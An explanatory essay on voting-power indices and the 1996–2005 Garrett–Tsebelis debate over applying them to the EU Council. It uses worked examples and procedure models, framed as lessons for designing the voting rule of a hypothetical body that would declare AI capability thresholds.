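# Do voting-power indices mislead institutional design? The Garrett–Tsebelis controversy and its lessons for bodies that declare AI thresholds

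## Voting-power indices and the Council of the European Union in the 1990s

A voting-power index uses a voting rule to calculate how often each voter's choice would decide the result, assuming nothing is known about what the voters want. These indices are most useful where votes carry unequal weight, as in the International Monetary Fund, companies with large and small shareholders, and the Council of the European Union (or Council of Ministers), where ministers of the member governments vote on the Union's laws. Many political scientists and economists calculated them for the Council in the 1990s. In *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism* (1996), the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis objected that the results mislead because they leave out governments' preferences and who makes the proposals. Several users of the indices replied, and the debate continued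 in journals until 2005.

The dispute matters to anyone drafting a voting rule for a new institution, such as a threshold body. This would be an international organisation with authority to declare that an AI system has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, which would trigger agreed duties such as a halt. Its founders would have to decide how many votes each state gets and how many are needed for a declaration, and a power index is an obvious tool for comparing the options.

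The indices measure a priori voting power, the influence a member has from the voting rule alone. A posteriori voting power is the influence a member has given actual preferences, alliances or procedures. The two can differ greatly. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) point out in *A Priori Voting Power* that the four largest states each had 10 votes in the Council after 1995, and nobody supposed that they therefore had equal influence over its decisions. States differ in diplomatic skill, political weight and how much their governments care about a given bill. Felsenthal and Machover compare equal a priori power to equality before the law, which does not guarantee equal outcomes.

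### Why votes are not power

From 1958 to 1972 the Council had six members. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1, for a total of 17. A qualified majority, a required share of votes above one half, was 12 votes.

Luxembourg's one vote could never change the outcome. It would have mattered only if the yes votes of the other five states totalled exactly 11, but their weights were all even numbers, so their total was always even.

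A member is pivotal (or decisive) when a change in its vote would change the result, and each such case is a swing. If one leaves Luxembourg aside, seven combinations of states reach 12 votes:

| States voting yes | Votes | Pivotal members |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 12 | France, Germany, Italy |
| France, Germany, Italy, Belgium | 14 | France, Germany, Italy |
| France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands | 14 | France, Germany, Italy |
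| France, Germany, Italy, Belgium, Netherlands | 16 | none |
| France, Germany, Belgium, Netherlands | 12 | all four |
| France, Italy, Belgium, Netherlands | 12 | all four |
| Germany, Italy, Belgium, Netherlands | 12 | all four |

France, Germany and Italy have five swings each, and Belgium and the Netherlands have three each, for a total of 21. Each row can occur with Luxembourg voting yes or no, so a proposal passes in 14 of the 64 ways the six states can vote. The swings also double, to ten for each large state and six for each medium-sized one. Belgium had half of France's votes but three-fifths of its swings.

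Small changes to a rule can shift these counts in ways the weights do not show. For certain provisions of the Coal and Steel Treaty, the *Treaty establishing a Single Council and a Single Commission* required the 12 votes to come from at least four states. This made Luxembourg pivotal when the three large states voted yes and Belgium and the Netherlands voted no, because the large states had the 12 votes but needed a fourth state. That is one of the 32 ways the other five could vote, so Luxembourg's power was slight but no longer zero.

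### The three measures

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist trained in mathematics, published the oldest measure of voting power in 1946. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace his interest to the founding of the United Nations and the hope that it might grow into a world government. Students of voting hardly noticed his paper. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, came upon much the same idea in 1965 while criticising weighted voting as a way to satisfy the Supreme Court's rulings on equal representation.

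The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the probability that a member is pivotal when every other member votes yes or no independently with chance one half. With n members there are 2^(n−1) ways in which the others can vote, all equally likely, so

Penrose–Banzhaf measure of a member = (number of that member's swings) ÷ 2^(n−1).

For France in 1958 this is 10/32, or 5/16. For Belgium it is 6/32, or 3/16, and for Luxembourg 0.

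Penrose reached the same number from a country's success rate, which is how often it gets the outcome it wants, whether or not it caused that outcome. The result went France's way in 42 of the 64 possible votes. Luxembourg got its way in 32 of the 64 by luck alone, so the raw success rate overstates every country's power. To correct for luck, Penrose doubled the success rate and subtracted one. This gives 2 × 42/64 − 1 = 5/16 for France, which is again its probability of being pivotal, and 0 for Luxembourg.

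Felsenthal and Machover also express voting power in money. Suppose someone will gain £1 million if the 1958 Council passes a bill and lose £1 million if it does not, and has no idea how any state will vote. The bill passes in 14 of the 64 equally likely combinations of votes, so this person expects to lose £562,500. Controlling France's vote would reduce the expected loss to £250,000, so it would be worth paying up to £312,500 (5/16 of £1 million) for France's vote, but nothing for Luxembourg's.

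The Banzhaf index is the same measure rescaled so that all members' values add up to 1:

Banzhaf index of a member = (that member's swings) ÷ (all members' swings together).

This gives France, Germany and Italy 5/21 each, Belgium and the Netherlands 3/21 each, and Luxembourg 0. The denominator is the total number of swings, which is needed for the values to add up to 1. Garrett and Tsebelis instead describe it as the number of "vulnerable" coalitions, those that at least one member could bring down by leaving. The table above has six of these, and dividing by six would give France 5/6 and a total well over 1.

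Rescaling also discards information, so the Banzhaf index is useful for comparing members under one rule but is a poor guide when the rule changes. When Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, Ireland's probability of being pivotal fell slightly, from 0.0508 to 0.0498, but its Banzhaf index rose from 0.041 to 0.046 because most other members lost more.

Penrose–Banzhaf values also cannot be added together to give the power of a bloc. In 1958 France, Germany and Belgium had values of 5/16, 5/16 and 3/16, which add up to 0.8125. If the three had agreed always to vote together, they would have become a single voter with 10 votes. That voter would be pivotal whenever Italy, the Netherlands and Luxembourg supplied at least 2 more votes between them, which happens in six of the eight ways those three can vote, or 0.75. The two figures differ because the measure is based on the assumption that members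 vote independently, and such a pact creates a different voting body.

The third measure has another origin. Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, and Martin Shubik, an economist, proposed it in 1954 as an application of Shapley's general formula for what a player can expect to gain from a game in which players bargain and form coalitions. Felsenthal and Machover accordingly read it as an expected share of a prize that goes to the winning side. To calculate it, one imagines the members joining a coalition one at a time and looks for the member whose vote completes a winning coalition:

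Shapley–Shubik index of a member = (orderings in which that member's vote completes a winning coalition) ÷ n!

where n! (n factorial) is the number of ways to put n members in order. In this calculation "pivotal" refers to the member who tips the total over the line in a given ordering. In the Council of 1958 each large state has 7/30, Belgium and the Netherlands have 3/20 each, and Luxembourg again has 0. Those values are close to the Banzhaf index (0.233 against 0.238 for France, 0.150 against 0.143 for Belgium), and in many voting bodies the two are fairly similar, though not in all.

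The two indices differ because they weight the same swings differently. Napel and Widgrén explain in *Strategic Power Revisited* (2002) that the Penrose–Banzhaf measure gives every coalition the same weight, 1/2^(n−1). The Shapley–Shubik index weights a coalition in proportion to the number of orderings that produce it with the member in question arriving last. Shapley and Shubik called these orderings a convenient conceptual device, so using the index does not require believing that ministers join coalitions in random order.

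### Seven equal members and five votes

Garrett and Tsebelis built their argument on a simpler body, so it recurs throughout the dispute. It has seven members with one vote each, and a proposal needs five votes to pass. The real Council required about the same share in all its versions up to the 1990s.

A member is pivotal here when exactly four of the other six vote yes. Those six can vote in 64 ways, 15 of which have exactly four yes votes, so the Penrose–Banzhaf measure is 15/64, or about 23 per cent. All seven members are alike, so each has a Banzhaf index of 1/7. The Shapley–Shubik index is also 1/7, because the fifth member in any ordering completes the majority and each member is fifth in one-seventh of the orderings.

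Such a body would pass a proposal in 29 of the 128 possible votes, since 21 have exactly five members in favour, 7 have six and 1 has all seven. This is again about 23 per cent, but the similarity to the previous figure is a coincidence.

Moving the threshold changes a good deal that the two relative indices do not register:

| Votes needed, of 7 | A random proposal passes | A member is pivotal | Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices |
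|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64/128 | 20/64 | 1/7 |
| 5 | 29/128 | 15/64 | 1/7 |
| 6 | 8/128 | 6/64 | 1/7 |
| 7 | 1/128 | 1/64 | 1/7 |

Under unanimity every member has a veto, yet the probability of being pivotal is at its lowest. Separating two kinds of influence, as the American sociologist James Coleman did in 1971, resolves the paradox. A member's power to prevent action is the probability, given that a proposal passes, that the member could have stopped it by changing its vote. Its power to initiate action is the probability, given that a proposal fails, that the member could have saved it by changing its vote. With five votes needed, these are 15/29 (about 52 per cent) and 15/99 (about 15 per cent). With all seven needed, the power to prevent is 1 and the power to initiate is 1/127. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the harmonic mean of the two, but a designer who cares more about wrongful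 action than wrongful inaction, or the reverse, will want to consider them separately.

### The Council after 1995

Austria, Finland and Sweden joined the Union on 1 January 1995 and brought its membership to fifteen. The Council then had 87 votes, of which 62 made a qualified majority, so that 26 votes against were enough to block. No fewer than eight states could reach the threshold together. The power values in the table are those of Felsenthal and Machover:

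| Member states | Votes each | Penrose–Banzhaf measure | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom | 10 | 0.1129 | 0.112 |
| Spain | 8 | 0.0934 | 0.092 |
| Belgium, Greece, Netherlands, Portugal | 5 | 0.0594 | 0.059 |
| Austria, Sweden | 4 | 0.0484 | 0.048 |
| Denmark, Finland, Ireland | 3 | 0.0363 | 0.036 |
| Luxembourg | 2 | 0.0229 | 0.023 |

By 1995 states' shares of a priori power were close to their shares of the votes. Germany had 11.5 per cent of the votes and 11.2 per cent of the swings, and Luxembourg had 2.3 per cent of both. Governments could have learned something startling about their voting rule from an index in 1958, but by 1995 they could learn much less from one about relative shares. The index still showed how far every large state's absolute power had fallen, from 0.3125 in 1958 to 0.1129.

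Under almost every procedure, only the European Commission, the Union's executive, could introduce legislation. National governments choose its members. The Commission had to produce a proposal when the Council asked for one and, after the Maastricht Treaty, also when the European Parliament did. The Council decided whether a proposal became law. This required unanimity on some subjects, such as taxation, and a qualified majority on a growing number of others.

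The Parliament's role depended on the legislative procedure, and Garrett and Tsebelis describe four main ones. Under consultation, the Parliament only gave advice. The Council could accept the Commission's text by qualified majority but needed unanimity to amend it. Under cooperation, which the Single European Act introduced, the Parliament could also propose amendments, and the Commission took up about three in four of them and put them to the Council. If the Parliament rejected the Council's position, only a unanimous Council could go ahead. Under codecision, which came with Maastricht, the Council and Parliament tried to agree on a joint text in a conciliation committee. If they failed, the Council could reaffirm its own version and the Parliament could reject it by an absolute majority. Under assent, used for matters such as the admission of new members, the Council had to be unanimous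 and a majority of the Parliament had to agree. A power index for the Council covers only the ministers' vote, and one of the main points in dispute is how much the right to make proposals adds to or takes from the power of that vote.

### Why the studies multiplied

The voting weights mattered less in the Council's first three decades than the treaty text suggests. Under the Luxembourg compromise, which held from at least 1966 until 1986, a proposal in practice needed every government's consent, so there was little point in comparing how often each government was pivotal.

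The Single European Act, in force from 1987, changed this by introducing qualified majority voting for most laws on the internal market. The rule was the outcome of a bargain. Koenig and Braeuninger (1998), drawing on Garrett's earlier work, recount that a southern group and Ireland would have preferred a simple majority, the United Kingdom and Denmark wanted to keep unanimity, and the qualified majority supported by Germany, France and the Benelux countries prevailed. The Maastricht Treaty followed in 1993. Governments could now be outvoted on matters of substance, so their voting weights became worth disputing.

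Enlargement was the other motive, because every new member changes the voting arithmetic for all the old ones, sometimes in odd ways. When the United Kingdom, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, the new weights raised Luxembourg from 1 vote to 2 and the large states from 4 to 10. Luxembourg fell from a quarter of Germany's votes to a fifth, yet it went from never being pivotal to being pivotal about 2 per cent of the time. When Greece joined in 1981, Luxembourg with 2 votes had exactly the same a priori power as Denmark and Ireland with 3. Felsenthal and Machover attribute such results mostly to blunders in allocating the weights.

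By the early 1990s, several members of the European Free Trade Association, a looser grouping outside the Community, had applied to join. In *Admission of European Free Trade Association states to the European Community* (1993), the political scientist Madeleine Hosli calculated the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices for various combinations of entrants and assumed voting weights. She found that enlargement would increase the voting power of Luxembourg, the smallest member, and reduce that of every other existing member. Adding members makes more coalitions possible, including more that need Luxembourg's 2 votes to win. For Spain, she projected a fall in the Banzhaf index from 0.109 to 0.092 under a partial enlargement, the same value that Felsenthal and Machover later reported for the actual Council of fifteen. Hosli expected the distribution of votes to matter more and more, partly because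 of the Single European Act and partly because of pressure to publish how governments voted.

The applicants, in turn, wanted to know how much say membership would give them. The Finnish, Norwegian and Swedish applications prompted the Finnish scholars Herne and Nurmi (1993) to study this question in *The Distribution of A Priori Voting Power*. They started from a common argument for joining, that Community rules would bind outsiders anyway, while members would have at least some influence over them. Widgrén, another Finnish scholar, wrote several pieces on how much power the entrants would have and how it might differ between trade policy and social regulation. Interest in voting power had meanwhile declined in the United States after the courts turned against weighted voting in local legislatures. In Europe, the controversy over the new weights of 1995 drew in more researchers, and the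 prospect of further enlargement kept them working on the subject.

### The exchange, 1996 to 2005

- Spring 1996: Garrett and Tsebelis published their critique in *International Organization*, the journal that had printed Hosli's study three years before, and took that study as their main example.
- July 1999: the *Journal of Theoretical Politics* ran a symposium of five papers. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, opened against the indices. Jan-Erik Lane and Sven Berg defended them in *Relevance of Voting Power*, as did Manfred Holler and Mika Widgrén in *Why Power Indices for Assessing European Union Decision-Making?* Garrett and Tsebelis answered both pairs in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999). Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt took a middle position in *Strategic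 Power in the European Union*, critical of the existing indices but with a new one to offer.
- 2001: the same journal printed three replies. Felsenthal and Machover (2001), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, sided with the defenders on the use of indices while finding fault with all five papers. Garrett and Tsebelis held to their position in *Even More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices in the European Union*. Holler (2001), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, a reply under the same title, defended his and Widgrén's paper against Felsenthal and Machover.
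- 2002: Napel and Widgrén sought a framework that would serve both camps.
- 2005: the defenders of 1999 parted company. Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, opposed building preferences into an index, Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, supported it, and Braham and Holler (2005), in *Power and Preferences Again*, had the last word in the journal.

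## The critics' case: indices leave out preferences and proposals

Garrett and Tsebelis objected that the power indices describe an imaginary Council, in which any group of governments is as likely to vote together as any other and nobody in particular writes the proposals. They did not dispute the arithmetic. They expected index studies to overrate governments with extreme views, especially the British government with its ten votes, and to underrate governments in the middle, especially those of small states such as Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. They also expected the studies to miss changes in legislative procedure that moved European policy without changing how many votes any government had.

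Hosli, their main example, paid more attention to the politics around the Council than most users of the indices did. She noted that Danish and British preferences often seemed close, as did those of France, Germany and the Benelux countries. But she treated this as extra information about what governments would do with their power, while Garrett and Tsebelis thought that preferences help determine how much power a government has.

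### Coalitions that cannot form

Garrett and Tsebelis use a spatial model of a simplified Council, in which seven governments vote and a proposal needs five votes to pass. They place the governments on a line from less to more European integration and number them 1 to 7 from left to right. Each government has an ideal point, the policy it likes best, and it likes other policies less the further they are from that point.

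Consider the coalition of governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, or 12346 for short. It has five votes, so a power index counts it along with every other group of five. Garrett and Tsebelis argue that it can never form, wherever the status quo lies:

- If the status quo is to the left of government 1, any change that all five members support is a move to the right, and government 5 will vote for it too.
- If the status quo is to the right of government 6, all five members want to move policy to the left, and so does government 5.
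- If the status quo is between governments 1 and 6, every possible change takes policy further from at least one of them, so the five cannot agree on anything.

When government 5 joins, the coalition has at least six members and still wins if any one of them leaves, so no member is pivotal.

In William Riker's theory of coalitions, parties forming a cabinet admit no more partners than they need, because fewer partners means more ministries for each. But the Council has no ministries to hand out, and nobody can stop a government from voting for a proposal it likes. This argument assumes that a government loses nothing by voting yes. To avoid criticism at home, a government might vote against a proposal it privately likes, but Garrett and Tsebelis thought this unlikely because Council votes were largely secret.

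A connected coalition is one that leaves out no member whose ideal point lies between those of its members. There are 21 ways to choose five governments out of seven, but only three of them are connected: 12345, 23456 and 34567. Garrett and Tsebelis counted how often each government appears in these three and divided by the total of 15 appearances:

| Government | Connected coalitions of five | Index from connected coalitions | Banzhaf index |
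|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/15 | 1/7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2/15 | 1/7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3/15 | 1/7 |
| 4 | 3 | 3/15 | 1/7 |
| 5 | 3 | 3/15 | 1/7 |
| 6 | 2 | 2/15 | 1/7 |
| 7 | 1 | 1/15 | 1/7 |

The three governments in the middle now have three times the power of those at the ends, although all seven have the same vote.

These numbers are not quite right, even on the critics' own assumptions. Felsenthal and Machover pointed out that the test applies only to the governments voting yes. Governments voting no also choose the option nearer to their ideal point, so they should have to be connected as well. This eliminates 23456, because governments 1 and 7 would have to vote together against a change that everyone between them supports, yet government 7 would support a move to the right and government 1 would support a move to the left. Only 12345 and 34567 are left, which gives 2/10 each to governments 3,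 4 and 5 and 1/10 each to the other four, so the middle still has more power than the ends, but only twice as much.

Felsenthal and Machover also objected to the claim that the coalition 12346 has a probability of 1/21 according to the indices. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure treats all 128 ways of voting as equally likely, so the probability is 1/128. This correction matters less, since a yes voter is pivotal only in the 21 cases where exactly five governments vote yes.

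The argument also works when policy has two dimensions, such as how strict a limit on car emissions should be and how much it may vary between countries. Suppose the ideal points of governments 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle and government 4's ideal point is inside it. For any proposal, a straight line separates the points nearer to the proposal from those nearer to the status quo. If all three corners of the triangle are on the proposal's side of the line, the whole triangle is, including government 4's ideal point. Governments 1, 2 and 3 therefore cannot all favor a proposal over the status quo unless government 4 does too.

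Garrett and Tsebelis illustrate this with six governments at the corners of a hexagon and a seventh inside it. A power index counts six coalitions of five that leave out the seventh government. Only one of the six can form, and if the seventh government moves slightly towards the middle, none can. They mention that Roland Stephen had mapped governments' real positions on car emissions in two dimensions and that one could calculate a power index from his map, but they do not calculate it, so all their numbers come from invented examples.

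### Whether governments' positions are stable

A government gains lasting power from being in the middle only if it is usually there. If the governments lined up in a new order on every bill, each would be at the centre about as often as at the edge, and the differences would cancel out over many bills. Garrett and Tsebelis therefore accepted that if preferences were random across issues, one might defend the indices as the best feasible approximation to governments' influence over all the Union's business.

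Garrett and Tsebelis denied that preferences were random. Germany and the United Kingdom had ten votes each, but journalists and scholars had described the United Kingdom as isolated ever since it joined, because its politicians and citizens valued national sovereignty so highly. The wealthy north and the less developed south also clashed repeatedly. At Maastricht, for example, Spain demanded money from the new cohesion funds to offset the costs of moving towards a single currency. Research on the internal market programme had found that the same countries tended to win or lose from it. Garrett and Tsebelis predicted that the entry of Austria, Finland and Sweden would help Germany and weaken the United Kingdom further. An index treated the new members as equally likely to side with either country, which Garrett and Tsebelis thought nobody who knew European politics would expect.

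The critics compared the assumption behind the indices to the motion of gas molecules in a container, where any two molecules may be close together at any moment. They argued that it is easier to predict which European governments will hold similar positions.

This evidence is suggestive, but it consists of the general opinion of observers. The article contains no voting records, which were hard to get for a body that voted in secret. British isolation is the most useful example because it affected many subjects at once. The north–south conflict was largely about money, so it is little help in working out which governments would be in the middle on, say, a bill about food labelling. Garrett and Tsebelis wrote that coalitions depend on the issue. If so, an index is a poor guide to a single bill, but to show that it also misjudges a government's influence over all bills, they needed positions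 that persist from one subject to the next.

They still held this view five years later. In a 2001 passage quoted by Napel and Widgrén, they wrote that the United Kingdom tended to hold extreme views and that Germany was generally closer to the centre.

### Who makes the proposal

Hosli had studied the Council alone, arguing that it made the final decision on new legislation. Garrett and Tsebelis replied that the power to make proposals that others find hard to amend matters at least as much as the power to accept or reject them. They called this agenda-setting power and distinguished it from the Commission's formal right to draft bills. Drafting a text gave the Commission no advantage when the Council needed unanimity both to pass and to amend it, because the governments could amend it as easily as pass it.

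To compare the procedures, Garrett and Tsebelis kept the seven governments on the line and added the Commission and the Parliament. Policy starts at government 1's ideal point, where vetoes under the Luxembourg compromise had left it. Everyone else wants more integration. The Commission and the Parliament want more than any government does, so they are to the right of government 7. Commissioners owe their posts to national governments, but Garrett and Tsebelis cite evidence that commissioners become more favourable to integration after they arrive in Brussels.

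The model covers only the last steps of each procedure, when the participants know one another's preferences and expect that a failed bill will not return soon. One can then work backwards, first finding which proposals the last voters would accept and then which of those the proposer likes best.

Under unanimity, policy stays at 1, because Government 1 already has its favourite policy and votes against any departure from it. The Parliament's veto under the assent procedure makes no difference, since the Parliament would never use it against a step towards more integration.

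Under consultation, the Commission needs five votes and wants as much integration as it can get, so it seeks the support of governments 3 to 7. Government 3 is the hardest of these to satisfy and is therefore pivotal. It would most like policy to be at 3, but it cannot choose that. It has to choose between the proposal and the status quo. If the governments are evenly spaced, the status quo is two steps to the left of its ideal point, so it will accept anything less than two steps to the right:

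furthest acceptable policy = 2 × (pivotal government's ideal point) − (status quo) = 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.

The Commission therefore proposes a policy just short of government 5's ideal point, and governments 3 to 7 outvote governments 1 and 2. Making the proposal more moderate would take all seven votes, and governments 5, 6 and 7 have no reason to agree.

Under this formula, the Commission's power depends on how unhappy the pivotal government is with the status quo. If policy were already at 3, the result would be 2 × 3 − 3 = 3, and the Commission could not change policy. The deadlock before 1987 had left policy far from what most governments wanted, which made the Commission's position unusually strong.

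The cooperation procedure let the Parliament share this power, because an amendment the Commission had accepted was as hard for the Council to change as the Commission's own text. Tsebelis, who had written about this in 1994, called it conditional agenda-setting power because it depended on the Commission's agreement. In the model, the Commission and the Parliament want similar things, so they agree on the same proposal as before and policy again ends just short of 5. Garrett and Tsebelis thought the Parliament's right to reject the Council's position was unimportant as long as the Parliament was more integrationist than every government, because it would then prefer almost anything the Council passed to the status quo.

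Garrett and Tsebelis got their most surprising result from the codecision procedure of the Maastricht Treaty. If conciliation failed, the Council made the last proposal, which the Parliament could only accept or reject. A coalition of governments 3 to 7 could offer the Parliament more integration than any other winning coalition, and anything government 3 preferred to the status quo was acceptable to the other four. The possible outcomes therefore ranged from 3 to 5. Garrett and Tsebelis predicted an outcome of 3 because they expected government 3, whose vote the coalition needed, to get its way.

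The model implied that the Parliament had lost power at Maastricht, although most experts on the Parliament believed it had gained power because it could now veto legislation. In the model, the Parliament had given up influence over what the Council voted on in exchange for the right to refuse a proposal it would want to accept anyway. Garrett and Tsebelis predicted that integration would slow down in new policy areas, but codecision was too recent for them to test this.

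| Procedure | Who makes the last proposal | Governments needed to pass it | Governments needed to amend it | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg compromise and assent | Commission, without agenda-setting power | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Consultation | Commission | 5 | 7 | just short of 5 |
| Cooperation | Parliament and Commission together | 5 | 7 | just short of 5 |
| Codecision under Maastricht | Council | 5 | 5 | 3 |

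Each government has one vote throughout, so its Banzhaf index is 1/7 in every row. The unscaled Penrose–Banzhaf measure rises from 1/64 to 15/64 when unanimity ends. It then stays at 15/64 for the other three procedures, although policy moves from almost 5 back to 3.

The codecision result is less secure than the others. Government 4 is also indispensable to the coalition of 3 to 7, and Garrett and Tsebelis acknowledge that if it could credibly refuse anything but its own ideal point, the outcome would be 4. They consider it more reasonable that government 3 would prevail, but they do not derive this from the rules. The result also depends on where policy starts. The Council had already passed hundreds of internal market measures under cooperation, and the Parliament's new veto was valuable there because it could stop governments from undoing them. If voters elected a Parliament less integrationist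 than any government, it and the Council could use the same procedure to reverse some integration, for example by moving policy from 7 back to 5.

The Amsterdam Treaty reformed the Maastricht version of codecision from May 1999. In *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union* (2001), Tsebelis and Garrett wrote that this reform made the Parliament the Council's equal, because new laws under codecision now needed a majority in both. They cited codecision as an example of a mistake that governments made in one treaty and corrected in a later one.

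A further weakness is the assumption that a rejected proposal will not come back. If government 3 could vote no and expect a better offer next year, it would have less reason to accept a policy near 5. Garrett and Tsebelis recognise this and defend the assumption by noting that very few initiatives ended without a decision. This fits their view, but the same would happen if the Commission offered more moderate proposals to avoid a refusal.

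### Car emissions and safety at work

The main example is from 1989, when the Community was deciding on exhaust standards for small cars under the cooperation procedure. Garrett and Tsebelis quote the account in Francis Jacobs, Richard Corbett and Michael Shackleton's book on the Parliament. The Council had adopted a common position with weaker standards than the Parliament had supported at its first reading. The Parliament wanted standards as strict as those in the United States and Sweden. Some governments agreed, but they were a minority in the Council.

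The Parliament's environment committee drafted amendments to restore the stricter standards. Before the final vote, members told the Commission that if it did not accept the amendments, the Parliament would reject the common position. The Council was too divided to override a rejection, so the bill would have failed. The Commission gave in and put the stricter standards into its revised proposal.

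The Council then had three months to approve the proposal by qualified majority, amend it unanimously, or let it fail. Unanimity was impossible because at least three governments agreed with the Parliament. Letting the proposal fail would have left the car industry with a divided market and no idea what standards to prepare for. A reluctant majority approved the stricter standards, which could add about £300 to the price of a small car.

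For Garrett and Tsebelis, this reluctant majority was like government 3 in their model. It accepted a policy it would not have chosen because the alternative was worse. The same governments, with the same votes, had earlier backed weaker standards, and the result changed when the Parliament gained control over what they voted on.

The case supports the claim about agenda setting well, but it differs from the model in some ways. The Parliament and the Commission disagreed, whereas the model gives them nearly the same preferences. The Parliament also won by threatening to reject the common position, and the model treats the right to reject as unimportant. The threat worked because a failed bill would have damaged the car industry. Voting rights inside the Council mattered too, since the Parliament's allies there could block any amendment. One successful case cannot show how often the Parliament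 got its way.

Their other example is a set of laws on health and safety at work from 1989 and 1990, including laws on machinery and display screens. Volker Eichener concluded that the level of protection in these laws was at least as high as in any of the Community's twelve members, and apparently higher. This is puzzling if one thinks of Community law as a compromise between governments.

One possible explanation is that each government had wanted stricter rules all along but hesitated to adopt them alone, because its own firms would have borne a cost that their competitors did not. Garrett and Tsebelis rejected this because common rules would still burden European firms competing with the rest of the world. They preferred an explanation from their model. Suppose governments 4 to 7 all have their ideal points at 4. Every government would rather have 4, but the Commission and the Parliament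 can still get almost 5 because government 3 will accept it. The Council needs unanimity to amend the proposal to 4, and governments 1 and 2 refuse to vote for any increase in regulation because they want to be on record at home as opposing it.

This explanation requires governments to vote against something they prefer in order to please people at home. Garrett and Tsebelis had dismissed that possibility in their earlier argument about connected coalitions, on the grounds that Council votes were secret. They also have little evidence against the first explanation, since governments that trade mostly with one another might well accept some disadvantage in other markets. The emissions case is therefore much better evidence for agenda-setting power than the safety laws are.

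### What the critics wanted instead

Garrett and Tsebelis would ask who makes the final proposal, to whom, and under what voting rule, instead of computing an index. Their approach requires information about preferences and the status quo, and it produces a prediction about policy rather than a number for each member. It belongs to non-cooperative game theory, which specifies who moves when and what they can do at each step. The Shapley–Shubik index comes from cooperative game theory, which leaves out the sequence of moves and models only which coalitions can win.

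In 2001 Tsebelis and Garrett applied this approach to the Union's whole history and included the European Court of Justice. They argue that courts and officials have more freedom when legislators find it harder to pass new laws, because legislators are then less able to overrule them. Under the Luxembourg compromise the Council passed little, the Commission could achieve little through proposals, and the Court did most to advance integration by interpreting the founding treaty. After the Single European Act, qualified majority voting made the Commission the main driving force and reduced the Court's freedom to interpret ordinary legislation. After Maastricht and Amsterdam the Parliament became a powerful legislator and the Commission lost much of its control over proposals. But laws now needed the agreement of both the Council and the Parliament, so deadlock became more likely, and the Commission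 and the Court regained some freedom to apply and interpret the law.

The Council's voting weights did not change between 1995 and the publication of this analysis. A power index for the Council would therefore have been the same before and after the Amsterdam Treaty, which Tsebelis and Garrett regarded as completing a new era in the Union's politics.

Garrett and Tsebelis became more opposed to the indices over time. By 1999 several scholars had tried to build preferences or procedures into an index. In their first paper of that year, Garrett and Tsebelis called these efforts ingenious but argued that including preferences this way gave unstable and misleading results, and that no index, however sophisticated, could represent the strategic side of a legislative procedure. They considered the problems "congenital". They also asked why governments would ever vote as a bloc if, as some index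 studies implied, this reduced their combined power.

Lane and Berg, as well as Holler and Widgrén, agreed that indices could not take the Union's institutional structure into account. In their second 1999 paper, Garrett and Tsebelis argued that this admission was enough to judge the research programme a failure. They added that the programme's results depended on how a researcher divided the possible states of the world.

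Garrett and Tsebelis (2001), in *Even More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, called for "a moratorium on the proliferation of index-based studies". Napel and Widgrén, who quote the phrase, disagreed with the call but accepted much of the reasoning behind it. They thought no one could understand the Union's decisions from the voting weights and the majority rule alone. Other index researchers reached similar conclusions. Hosli, whose study had been the critics' first target, took up their concept in *Power, Connected Coalitions, and Efficiency*. She also warned that enlargement would make the status quo harder to change unless the Council lowered its majority threshold. *Mostly Sunny* (2014), a survey of research on power indices, concedes that analysing the balance between the Commission, the Council's members and the Parliament takes more than an index.

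These concessions concern how the Union actually makes decisions, but Garrett and Tsebelis meant their criticism to apply to the design of institutions as well. If the governments signing a treaty are rational, they choose a procedure for the policies they expect from it, so they first have to work out what each procedure would produce. On this view, a government negotiating its voting weight needs to know who will write the proposals, what happens if none passes, and where the other governments stand. Defenders of the indices replied that people drafting a constitution should set aside what particular governments want. According to Napel and Widgrén, Garrett and Tsebelis dismissed this reply in 2001 as a "mantra".

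## The defenders' case: a constitution should be judged without knowing who wants what

Defenders of the indices argue that a voting rule outlasts the governments that use it, so its drafters should ask whether it treats members fairly whatever those members turn out to want. Germany, the United Kingdom and Luxembourg, for example, had the same number of Council votes after the 1995 enlargement as in 1973, although each had had several governments in between. The defenders therefore think a drafter should deliberately set aside the information about preferences that Garrett and Tsebelis considered essential to analysing the Council.

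### Fairness behind a veil of ignorance

The defenders took the phrase "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society without knowing what place they would have in it. Someone who might turn out to be poor has a reason to care how the rules treat the poor. In the Council, the veil would hide which governments favour integration, which are allies and what bills will come up. That leaves only the members, their votes and the number of votes needed, which Felsenthal and Machover call an "empty shell".

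Felsenthal and Machover think it would be very wrong to tailor a constitution to one pattern of preferences, because such patterns do not last. A left-to-right ordering may work for a national parliament, but the Council's members are governments whose policies and alliances keep changing. They also vote on very different subjects, so Britain and Spain might be at opposite extremes on fishing and close together on something else. If the drafters of the 1995 weights had given Britain extra votes because it was so often isolated, Britain would have kept those votes after electing a government with different views on Europe.

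It is also unclear how a drafter could fairly use information about preferences. In the critics' seven-member example, the governments in the middle have three times the power of those at the ends. To equalize their power, a drafter would have to give governments 1 and 7 extra votes to compensate them for holding views few others share. Giving equal members equal votes seems fairer, even though an isolated government will still lose often.

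Felsenthal and Machover accept that one may prefer to study a posteriori power, and they call that work highly important. They object to the critics' claim that nobody should apply indices to the Union. That would follow only if constitutional fairness did not matter, a position they consider arbitrary.

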